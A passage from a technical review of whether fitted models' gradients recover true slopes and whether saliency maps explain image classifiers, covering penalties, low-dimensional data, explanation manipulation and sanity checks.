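When the penalty is estimated from the $Z_i$, the theorem adds a bound on the networks' slopes and an error term that shrinks like $1/m$. By the stated rates, this term is negligible once $m$ exceeds about $n^{(d+2s)/(d+4s)}$, which is smaller than the number of sales, so in the theory a very large set of unsold houses improves only the constants.

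The boundary condition matters more. With unlimited data and one uniform input, the penalised fit solves $-\lambda g''+g=f$ with $g'=0$ at both ends. For $f(x)=\cos\pi x$, which satisfies the condition, the solution is $f/(1+\lambda\pi^2)$. At $\lambda=0.005$, the value Ding and colleagues use in their one-input simulation, every slope is about 5 percent too small. For the straight line $f(x)=x$, which violates the condition, the fitted slope at a distance $u$ from the nearer end is about $1-e^{-u/\sqrt\lambda}$. With the same $\lambda$, this is nearly right in the middle but only about half the true slope at $u=0.05$. The average error still vanishes as $\lambda\to0$, though more slowly than the theorem's rate.

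Ding and colleagues say that the condition loses no generality, but it would fail for house prices that keep rising with size up to the largest house in the records. Their simulation does not test such a case, because the function they chose, $1+36x^2-59x^3+21x^5+0.5\cos\pi x$, has a slope of zero at both 0 and 1. With 40 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the penalised network followed both the function and its derivative, while the derivative of an unpenalised network was inaccurate and unstable near the ends. Even with the penalty, the largest errors were near the ends.

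They also claim that the method selects exactly the relevant inputs as $n$ grows, counting an input as relevant if its fitted slope is not identically zero. Convergence of the slopes does not guarantee this, because an irrelevant input's fitted slope can approach zero without ever reaching it. In practice the analyst would need a threshold, as in the kernel method of He and colleagues.

Smoothing after fitting and limiting the weights also give convergence, so a gradient penalty is not the only option, though Ding and colleagues call it "imperative", citing a ripple like the one in the first section.

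### Limiting the weights

In *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression*, Wu and Li (2024) use a smooth version of ReLU, $\log(1+e^x)-\log2$, and require the absolute values of all the weights to add up to at most $r$. Together, these choices bound the slopes and curvature of every network in the class without a gradient penalty.

A calculation shows why this helps. Let $g$ be the difference between the fitted network and $f$, and let $\Delta g$ be the sum of its second derivatives along each input. For uniform inputs, integration by parts gives

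$$\int\|\nabla g\|^2=-\int g\,\Delta g\;+\;\text{boundary term}\;\le\;\Bigl(\int g^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\Bigl(\int(\Delta g)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}+\;\text{boundary term}.$$

If the boundary term vanishes and the curvature is bounded, the squared slope error is at most on the order of the square root of the squared value error. Wu and Li obtain rates of $n^{-1/2}$ for the squared value error and $n^{-1/4}$ for the squared slope error. The dependence on the number of inputs is only logarithmic.

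The result avoids the curse of dimensionality because it assumes that $f$ is a network of the chosen size whose weights obey the limit. There is then no approximation error, and the problem is closer to fitting a known formula than to nonparametric regression. The constants are also large. For a network with three layers, 10,000 weights, $r=4$ and prediction errors that cannot exceed 1, the bound on the squared value error is informative only beyond 130 million observations.

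Written as root mean squared errors, the slope rates compare as follows:

| Method | Example assumptions on $f$ | Slope exponent | Data needed to halve slope error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible (Stone) | 10 inputs, smoothness 2 | 1/14 | 16,384 times |
| Gradient penalty (Ding and colleagues) | 10 inputs, smoothness 2, flat at the boundary | 1/18 | 262,144 times |
| Smoothing afterwards (Fan and colleagues) | composed of functions of two inputs, smoothness 2 | 1/6 | 64 times |
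| Limited weights (Wu and Li) | a network within the weight limit | 1/8 | 256 times |

The lower two rows look much better than the upper two only because they assume more about $f$.

### Early stopping and observed derivatives

Many practitioners stop training early instead of adding a penalty. Haas and colleagues give a formula for kernels trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). After time $t$, the fit retains a share $1-e^{-2t\mu}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$, while ridge regression retains $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. For small $\mu$ the two shares are nearly equal if $\lambda=1/(2t)$, so the rough calculation in the third section suggests that the slopes of an early-stopped kernel fit should converge about as fast as those of ridge regression. This argument is heuristic, and it applies to a network only as far as the network behaves like a fixed kernel.

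Stopping too late brings back the overfitting problem. For a class of kernels on the sphere with smoothness $s$, Haas and colleagues prove that the expected prediction error stays above a fixed level if training continues beyond a time of order $n^{2s/d}$.

Estimating slopes is much simpler when you can observe them. Ding and colleagues mention economists who have data on both a cost function and its derivatives. Noisy slope measurements are an ordinary regression target, so the theory of estimating values applies to them. If $f$ has smoothness 2, its slope has smoothness 1, and Stone's formula gives an exponent of $1/(d+2)$ instead of $1/(d+4)$. Halving the slope error then takes 8 times as much data with one input, instead of 32 times, but it still takes 4,096 times as much with ten inputs.

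### Networks as people train them

All three network theorems concern an exact minimiser of the training objective. Finding one is rarely feasible, and stochastic gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one. In their simulations, Fan and colleagues stopped training once the validation error had not improved for 20 passes through the data, and they used no other regularisation. The networks they tested were therefore not the minimisers that the theorem describes.

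Many networks in use are also larger than those covered by the theorem of Ding and colleagues. For ten inputs and $s=2$, the theorem requires about $n^{5/9}$ non-zero weights, which is roughly 2,000 for a million observations, ignoring constants. Many networks in use have more weights than observations, so the theorem does not establish whether their gradients are right or wrong.

An analyst can check a network for spikes and fine ripples by comparing scores computed on held-out inputs from exact gradients with scores from gradients smoothed over several window widths. If even a narrow window lowers the scores sharply, much of the raw gradient comes from fine structure that barely affects the predictions. If the scores agree, such structure probably contributes little to the gradients at those inputs, but the network's slopes may still differ from those of $f$, because the check doesn't detect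 smooth errors.

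## Inputs confined to a low-dimensional surface

When two inputs always move together, no sample, however large, shows what happens when one of them changes alone. Smoothing a fit or limiting its curvature removes spikes and ripples, but it doesn't supply this missing information.

In the second section's example, the number of rooms rises in exact proportion to floor area. We can rescale the two inputs so that $x_2=x_1$, and let the price be $x_1$. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1-4x_2$ then all predict every price perfectly, including the prices of new houses with the same proportion. But the first model's gradient implies that only floor area matters, the second's that only rooms matter, and the third's that an extra room lowers the price.

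A step of one unit in both inputs stays on the line $x_2=x_1$, where all the records lie, and raises the prediction by 1 under every model, so the data determine this response. The step $(1,-1)$ leaves the line, and the three models respond to it with changes of 1, $-1$ and 9. Splitting each gradient into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it separates what the data determine from what they don't:

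| Model | Gradient | Part along the line | Part off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(0.5,-0.5)$ |
| $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(-0.5,0.5)$ |
| $5x_1-4x_2$ | $(5,-4)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(4.5,-4.5)$ |

The same split works when the $d$ inputs lie on a curved surface of lower dimension $m$. At each point, the surface has an $m$-dimensional tangent space, made up of the directions in which one can take a small step without leaving the surface. If $P$ is the projection onto that space, the gradient is $P\nabla\hat f$ plus $(I-P)\nabla\hat f$. More data can determine the first part, but the second comes from the fitting method.

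Even the part along the line does not show how much each input contributes, because the shares depend on the inputs' units. If the agent records rooms in units half as large, then $x_2=2x_1$ and the part along the line becomes $(0.2,0.4)$. A step along the line is now $(1,2)$, so floor area contributes 0.2 to the price change and rooms contribute 0.8, whereas each contributed half before. The data determine only the total response, which is still 1.

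### Where the off-surface part comes from

Ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives the smallest weights that fit, which are $(0.5,0.5)$. Gradient descent preserves the initial difference between the weights, because each update adds a multiple of some data point $(x_1,x_1)$ and so changes both weights equally. Starting from $(3,0)$, it ends at $(2,-1)$. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues similarly that in deep networks, past training inputs span the gradients up to a component left over from the random initial weights.

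The theorems for finite differences and Tuo and Zou's theorems for kernel ridge regression assume a full-dimensional density, which excludes inputs confined to a low-dimensional surface. Without that assumption, the slopes of a kernel ridge fit can still converge, but to the wrong values. If the penalty shrinks slowly enough, the fit approaches the function of smallest norm that agrees with $f$ on the surface. For a smooth kernel that depends only on distance, data on a straight line make the fit symmetric about the line, so its slope perpendicular to the line is exactly zero. This zero comes only from the kernel's symmetry, but someone who saw the estimates settle as the sample grew could easily mistake their convergence for consistency.

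### Recovering the slopes along the surface

Aswani, Bickel and Tomlin (2011), in *Regression on manifolds*, estimate the slopes along the surface, which describe how the output changes when an input and everything tied to it change together. Like Ausset and colleagues, they fit a local plane, but they add the penalty $\lambda\|\Pi b\|^2$ on the slope vector $b$. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in which nearby data hardly vary, which the method finds from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of those data. The penalty therefore shrinks only the off-surface part of $b$.

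Aswani and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent and asymptotically normal when the number of inputs is fixed and the surface and function have three derivatives. On an $m$-dimensional surface, a bandwidth of order $n^{-1/(m+4)}$ gives a slope error of the same order, which is the rate local planes attain with $m$ inputs. With 100 inputs on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with about $2\times10^{31}$ times as much in the first section's table.

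Mukherjee, Wu and Zhou (2010), in *Learning gradients on manifolds*, show that the pairwise method of the third section needs no change at all, because short differences between inputs on a surface are nearly tangent to it. Their theorem assumes a compact surface, a density on it that varies smoothly, little probability near its edge, and a regression function with two continuous derivatives. For uniformly distributed data, the mean squared error of the along-surface gradient is of order

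$$n^{-\beta/(2m+7)},$$

where $\beta$, at most 1, measures how well the kernel's functions can approximate the true gradient. Even with $\beta=1$ and $m=2$, halving the root mean squared error takes about four million times as much data. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their general bound is loose. The useful part of the result is that $d$ does not appear in the exponent. *Learning sparse gradients for variable selection and dimension reduction* (2010) finds the same for a version that selects inputs, with the dimension of the surface replacing the number of inputs in the rate.

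Only the projection of the estimated vector onto the tangent space converges, and the analyst usually doesn't know the surface, which is needed to compute that projection. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the full vector does not converge to the gradient along the surface in general, so its entries are not guaranteed to approximate that gradient.

This problem does not affect predictions. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* that when the data lie exactly on an $m$-dimensional surface, the prediction error of ReLU networks can shrink at the optimal rate for $m$ inputs, up to a logarithmic factor. A network can therefore learn to predict from relatively few images while its gradient remains undetermined in most directions.

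The surface can also be part of the assumptions about $f$. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) assumes that the regression function depends on an input only through its projection onto a surface. The function's gradients then lie in the surface's tangent spaces, so the slope perpendicular to the surface is zero by assumption.

### Inputs that are almost collinear

Real inputs rarely lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Rooms and floor area might have a correlation of 0.99, which leaves a few small houses with many rooms. The data then determine both slopes, but give only a very imprecise estimate of one combination of them.

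Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and fit a straight line by least squares with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The slope along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has variance about $\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$. The slope along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ has variance about $\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$, which grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the standard errors are:

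| Correlation | Slope along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | Slope along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | Slope for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.9999 | 0.022 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the agent would need 10,000 times as many sales to learn the second slope as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs. Similarly, in a local fit, if the data within a radius $h$ form a slab of thickness $\tau$, the standard error of the slope across the slab is about $h/\tau$ times that of the slope along it.

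A ridge penalty hides the imprecision by making the error bars small, but it biases the estimates. With $\rho=0.9999$ and $\lambda=0.01$, it keeps 99.5 percent of the slope along $(1,1)$ and about 1 percent of the slope along $(1,-1)$. If the true slopes are $(1,0)$, the average estimate is about $(0.50,0.49)$.

In simulations by Aswani and colleagues, the inputs lay near a flat surface with about three quarters as many dimensions as there were inputs, plus a little measurement noise. These are average squared errors over 100 repetitions, measured against the true along-surface slopes:

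| Method | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6.74 | 0.59 |
| Ridge regression | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on the off-surface part | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on the off-surface part, plus a lasso penalty | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| Elastic net (ridge plus lasso) | 0.12 | 0.017 |

Learning the surface worked barely better than an ordinary ridge penalty here. The lasso helped much more, because half or more of the inputs had no coefficient of their own in the simulated function. Oddly, raising the variance of the measurement noise in the inputs from 0.01 to 0.10 cut the least-squares error at 100 observations from 6.74 to 1.26. Aswani and colleagues explain that this noise acts like a ridge penalty.

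### Changing the explanation without changing the predictions

If the data don't determine part of the gradient, someone can choose that part to mislead. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants using weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the gradient reveals severe discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which are a flat 40 percent of income. For every applicant, $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}=0$, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$, which makes gender look negligible.

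The new gradient correctly describes the new model, whose output would change sharply if an applicant's taxes did not match their income. The data contain no such applicant, so it is a mistake to read the gradient as a description of how the bank treats real applicants.

For curved surfaces, Anders and colleagues prove that a function on the surface can be extended to the whole space so that its slopes perpendicular to the surface take any smoothly varying values. Near a point on the surface, they use coordinates in which $z_{m+1},\dots,z_d$ are all zero exactly on the surface. Adding $\sum_i v_iz_i$ over these coordinates leaves the function's values on the surface unchanged and changes its perpendicular slopes by $v_i$. They then combine these local extensions into a single function.

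They conclude that a manipulator can match any target explanation with a mean squared error of at most $m/d$, after rescaling. That bound holds in coordinates aligned with the surface but can fail when the coordinates are pixels. Suppose all the images are uniform greys, so that $m=1$, and every entry of the gradient is 0.5. The sum of the entries is the model's response to brightening the whole image, and any manipulation that preserves the predictions leaves that response unchanged. No such manipulation can bring all the entries near $-0.5$, however many pixels there are. The manipulator controls only the part of the gradient that points off the surface, though for images that is usually most of it.

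Anders and colleagues trained networks to copy the outputs of an original classifier while producing gradients in the shape of the number 42. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On test images, the explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One manipulated network distorted the explanations from three gradient-based methods at once.

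In the earlier paper *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the image. They searched for a barely visible perturbation that kept the output almost constant but moved the explanation towards that of another picture, so that a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a cat. They tested this on 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

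The cause here is curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the set of inputs that share the same output, so it can turn quickly only where that set bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled within the set. Their remedy is to compute the explanation with each ReLU replaced by

$$\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x}),$$

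which limits the curvature in proportion to $\beta$. A value of about 1 largely restored the original explanations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) restates the argument in terms of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs.

Smoothing does not help with the bank's model, because the score is linear before the final conversion to a probability. Its gradient is therefore constant, and smoothing leaves it at $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. Anders and colleagues instead project the gradient onto the surface's tangent space. Two models that agree on the whole surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients must agree. For both versions of the bank's model, projection gives about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, and gender dominates again.

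The guarantee is weaker for trained networks. A manipulated network can closely match the original's outputs at the data points and still have different slopes between those points, as the ripple in the first section showed. Even so, the projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked similar in the image experiments. Training networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations was also much less successful.

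### Why robust networks have gradients that look meaningful

The gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small perturbations often show the outline of the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes this difference to the part of the gradient that points off the surface.

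Their first theorem follows from a short calculation. If we add random noise $u$ with a small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If we keep only the off-surface part of the noise, the average square is $\sigma^2\|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing the second average by the first gives the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. This share is 98.8 percent for the model $5x_1-4x_2$, 50 percent for $x_1$, and zero for $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Robustness off the surface and alignment with the surface are therefore almost the same property, and the theorem doesn't explain why training would produce either.

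Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that training with a penalty on the squared gradient should remove the off-surface part of the gradient first. The penalty is the sum of separate penalties on the along-surface and off-surface parts. Shrinking the along-surface part worsens the fit, because the classifier needs those slopes to separate the classes, but shrinking the off-surface part doesn't affect the fit to the data.

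To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 using three robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the tangent spaces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. As regularisation increased, off-surface sensitivity fell while along-surface sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, along-surface sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

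Srinivas and colleagues then compared the gradients with the directions in which a generative model finds an image of the given class more probable. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate strengths, where networks were both accurate and robust off the surface. This is good evidence that the off-surface part accounts for much of the noise in ordinary gradients. It is weaker evidence that the remaining part shows what the classifier relies on, because the comparison measures resemblance to likely images. (Whether saliency maps find the relevant pixels requires separate tests.)

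A second theorem shows that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on a "signal manifold", which excludes parts of the image that are independent of the class, such as an uninformative background. But this classifier is undefined off the data surface, so the theorem relies on extending the data distribution with noise from a generative model. The off-surface slopes therefore also depend on how the distribution is extended.

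Later evidence is mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds on the account and uses robust networks to keep edited images close to realistic ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those of each network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the inputs the network assigns to a class. Alignment was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This suggests that robust training leaves much of the mismatch with natural images in place, but it does not refute Srinivas and colleagues, because the measure compares whole sets of images rather than gradients at single images.

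### What projection costs

To project a gradient, the analyst must first estimate the tangent space. For the digit and clothing images, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image's nearest neighbours. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained an autoencoder and used the directions in which its decoder's output varies most. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they describe the task as expensive and challenging for larger collections such as ImageNet. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) also uses a decoder, taking differences between its outputs at nearby codes. With either decoder method, the explanation depends on a second learned model and is affected by that model's errors.

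The errors matter most when the off-surface part is large. Suppose the analyst of the bank's model estimates the line relating taxes to income, and the estimate is off by one degree. The manipulated gradient has an off-surface part of length 1,077, and $\sin 1^\circ$ of it, about 19, remains in the projected slope for the financial inputs. That is about twenty times the slope for gender, so gender still looks unimportant by comparison. The angle must be off by less than 0.05 degrees to bring the remainder below 0.9, and the bank could respond by raising its multiplier from 1,000 to 100,000.

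Such precision is easy to achieve for a flat tax but not for images. Even under favourable conditions, a plane fitted to neighbours within a distance $h$ on a surface with curvature of about 1 is tilted by roughly $h^2$ radians, so keeping the tilt to 0.05 degrees requires $h\approx0.03$. On a ten-dimensional surface, a ball of that radius contains a fraction of the data on the order of $0.03^{10}$, or about $6\times10^{-16}$.

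The analyst also has to choose the dimension $m$. Too small a value discards real slopes, and too large a value retains off-surface components.

Averaging gradients over nearby inputs avoids most of this computation. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that such averages align better with the surface on which a generative model's images lie, with no extra training. Averaging can cancel perpendicular slopes that vary from point to point, but not a slope that is the same everywhere, such as the one in the bank example.

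## Saliency maps of image classifiers

An image classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. To make a saliency map for a photograph that the classifier labels "dog", an analyst computes the gradient of the dog logit with respect to the pixels and displays the size of each entry as brightness.

Luo, Barut and Jin report in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* that David Baehrens and colleagues (2010) explained single classifications by approximating the classifier locally with a Parzen window, a weighted average over nearby points much like the kernel regressor of the second section. Karen Simonyan and colleagues (2013) then differentiated deep networks directly. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) summarise the Simonyan group's reasoning in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*.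 By Taylor expansion, the class score is roughly linear near a given image, so the gradient ranks the pixels by their effect on the score.

This reasoning supports a claim about how the fitted model responds to very small changes. People usually look at a saliency map for a different purpose, to find out which part of the photograph led the network to answer "dog". *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states the assumption that connects the two, which is that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. As with the house prices, a causal reading needs further assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes all gradient-based attributions as associational without them.

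### Changing the map without changing any probability

With two classes, dog and cat, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities (the softmax function) is

$$p_{\text{dog}}=\frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}}=\frac1{1+e^{-(f_1-f_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the logits matters. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to both, every probability stays the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function at all. For an image with two pixels and $g(x)=100x_2$:

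| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | $x_1$ | $x_1+100x_2$ |
| Cat logit | $-x_1$ | $-x_1+100x_2$ |
| Probability of dog | $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$ | $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$ |
| Gradient of the dog logit | $(1,0)$ | $(1,100)$ |
| Gradient of the difference in logits | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ |

The second pixel dominates the shifted network's saliency map, even though it has no effect on either network's probabilities. The same argument works for any number of classes. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates an alteration of this kind on VGG19, a standard image network. It badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

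Projecting the gradient onto the data surface, which exposed the manipulated models of the last section, does not help here, because $g$ can also vary along the surface. The remedy is to differentiate something that the probabilities determine, such as the difference between two logits or, with many classes, one logit minus the average of all of them. Differentiating the probability also works in principle, but its gradient is $p_{\text{dog}}\,p_{\text{cat}}\,(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$, and the factor $p_{\text{dog}}\,p_{\text{cat}}$ is about 0.0001 when the network gives one class a probability of 99.99 percent. Srinivas and Fleuret warn, for the closely related gradient of the loss, that noise can easily dominate values this small.

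They conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". That is true of an arbitrary network, but a calculation suggests that ordinary training removes most of the ambiguity. The last layer computes each logit as $w_j\cdot\phi(x)+b_j$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the layer before. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $j$ is the predicted probability $p_j$, minus 1 for the correct class. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so stochastic gradient descent changes the sum of the vectors $w_j$ only through weight decay, which shrinks it. With the settings that Shah and colleagues use (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005), the sum halves roughly every 1,400 steps at first. The average logit soon hardly depends on the image, so subtracting it from each logit makes little difference to the gradients. This argument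 does not cover manipulated networks, or networks trained with optimisers that rescale the gradient of each weight separately.

### Gradients as a model of what images look like

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients often show recognisable structure if the classification task does not require it. They treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images of class $i$, which makes the logit gradient the gradient of a log density. They hypothesise that maps look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

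To test it, they used penalties that improve or worsen the match while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then generated images by changing random inputs step by step to raise a class logit, and measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned these images to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
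|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty that improves the density | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty that worsens the density | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy the standard network kept. It kept more when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the density-matched or gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own. This suggests that a map can do well on such a test by reflecting what images look like in general.

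The density explanation is incomplete, though, because the gradient penalty gave the best generated images without any training on densities. This result seems to fit better with the later account by Srinivas and colleagues, in which such a penalty mainly removes the off-surface part of the gradient.

### Randomisation checks

In 2018 researchers judged saliency methods largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a useful method should pass:

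- **Parameter randomisation.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new maps with the originals. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.
- **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same cannot reflect the relation between images and labels.

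They applied the first test to Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and both tests to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did the coarse heatmaps that Grad-CAM makes from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random.

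After randomisation, maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the image no longer matched the originals in sign, but they still showed the outline of a bird because the outline came from the image. An analyst who looked only at brightness could mistake such a map for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues use a one-layer network to show why outlines appear without any learning. The network slides a 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the ReLU is active at all nine or at none, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, it is active at only some of them, so the gradient differs from its surroundings and marks the edge, even if the weights are random.

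*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the tests' results depend on the images, which limits what they reveal about a method. It uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and the tests did not favor either. The results probably differ for ordinary photographs because these have one prominent object, which a trained network and an edge detector will both outline.

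Passing is also weak evidence that a map is right. A method that displayed random numbers, using the network's weights only to seed the generator, would pass the parameter test.

### Whether large gradients mark the useful pixels

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption about relevance more directly. They rank the pixels of every image by gradient and make two copies of the dataset. In one copy they keep only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero, and in the other they keep only the bottom $k$ percent. They train a new network on each copy and compute

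$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy on top-}k\text{ images}-\text{accuracy on bottom-}k\text{ images}.$$

The difference is zero on average for a random ranking and positive if larger gradients mark more useful pixels. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting and repeated the experiments with adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered by small worst-case perturbations.

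| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | About zero at most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below $k=40\%$ | Positive, with few exceptions |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below $k=40\%$ | Positive, with few exceptions |

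For the two standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Training against stronger perturbations increased the score on all four datasets.

The score measures how much information the pixels contain, which may differ from what the original network used, because a retrained network can learn from pixels that the original ignored. The pattern of deleted pixels also depends on the predicted class, so its shape alone may reveal something about the label. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that retraining cannot settle the matter unless we know which features a network relies on, so they built a dataset to get around this.

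Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and setting the uninformative block to zero changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients of standard networks also highlighted only the digit.

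Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it can happen in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, using a simplified dataset that we can work through by hand. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label $y=\pm1$, and all the others are zero. The function

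$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 on all five coordinates that ever carry the signal and 0 on the rest, whichever coordinate carries the signal in a given example.

This gradient correctly describes the fitted model. If the signal is in $x_1$, raising $x_2$ would raise the output as much as raising $x_1$ would. However, the gradient does not show which coordinate led to this prediction. It also gives no information about the regression function, because the data consist of ten isolated points and do not determine any slope.

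The example also suggests how adversarial training helps, which Shah and colleagues leave as an open question for networks in general. They used perturbations of up to 0.35 per coordinate. At the example with $x_1=1$, lowering all five relevant coordinates by 0.35 takes $f$ from 1 to $-0.75$, so this classifier is not robust. A robust alternative ignores values below 0.5 in size:

$$\sum_{j=1}^5\bigl[\max(x_j-0.5,\,0)-\max(-x_j-0.5,\,0)\bigr].$$

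After any allowed perturbation, the signal coordinate is still at least 0.65 in size and the others are at most 0.35, so the sign of the output is always right. The gradient is now 1 on the signal coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Robustness forces the function to be flat near zero in each coordinate, which removes the leakage.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed model

SmoothGrad tries to reduce the noise in saliency maps by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients. Let $Z$ be normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and define the smoothed model $f_\sigma(x)=E[f(x+Z)]$. Differentiating inside the expectation gives

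$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=E[\nabla f(x+Z)].$$

SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a different model, up to sampling error. The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this, because a noisy input falls on a kink with probability zero.

The identity fails if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging. Take two pixels and

$$f(x)=x_1+\frac{\sin(1000x_1)+\sin(1000x_2)}{100}.$$

The ripples change the output by at most 0.02. With $\sigma=0.01$, the averages are:

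| Average over noisy copies | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Absolute slope | 6.40 | 6.37 |
| Variance of the slope | 50 | 50 |

The plain average recovers the trend in the first pixel. The average of absolute slopes makes the two pixels look equally important, because positive and negative ripples no longer cancel. VarGrad, a variant that Adebayo and colleagues describe, corresponds to the last row and loses the trend completely. Taking absolute values after averaging is harmless because it discards only the sign of the smoothed slope.

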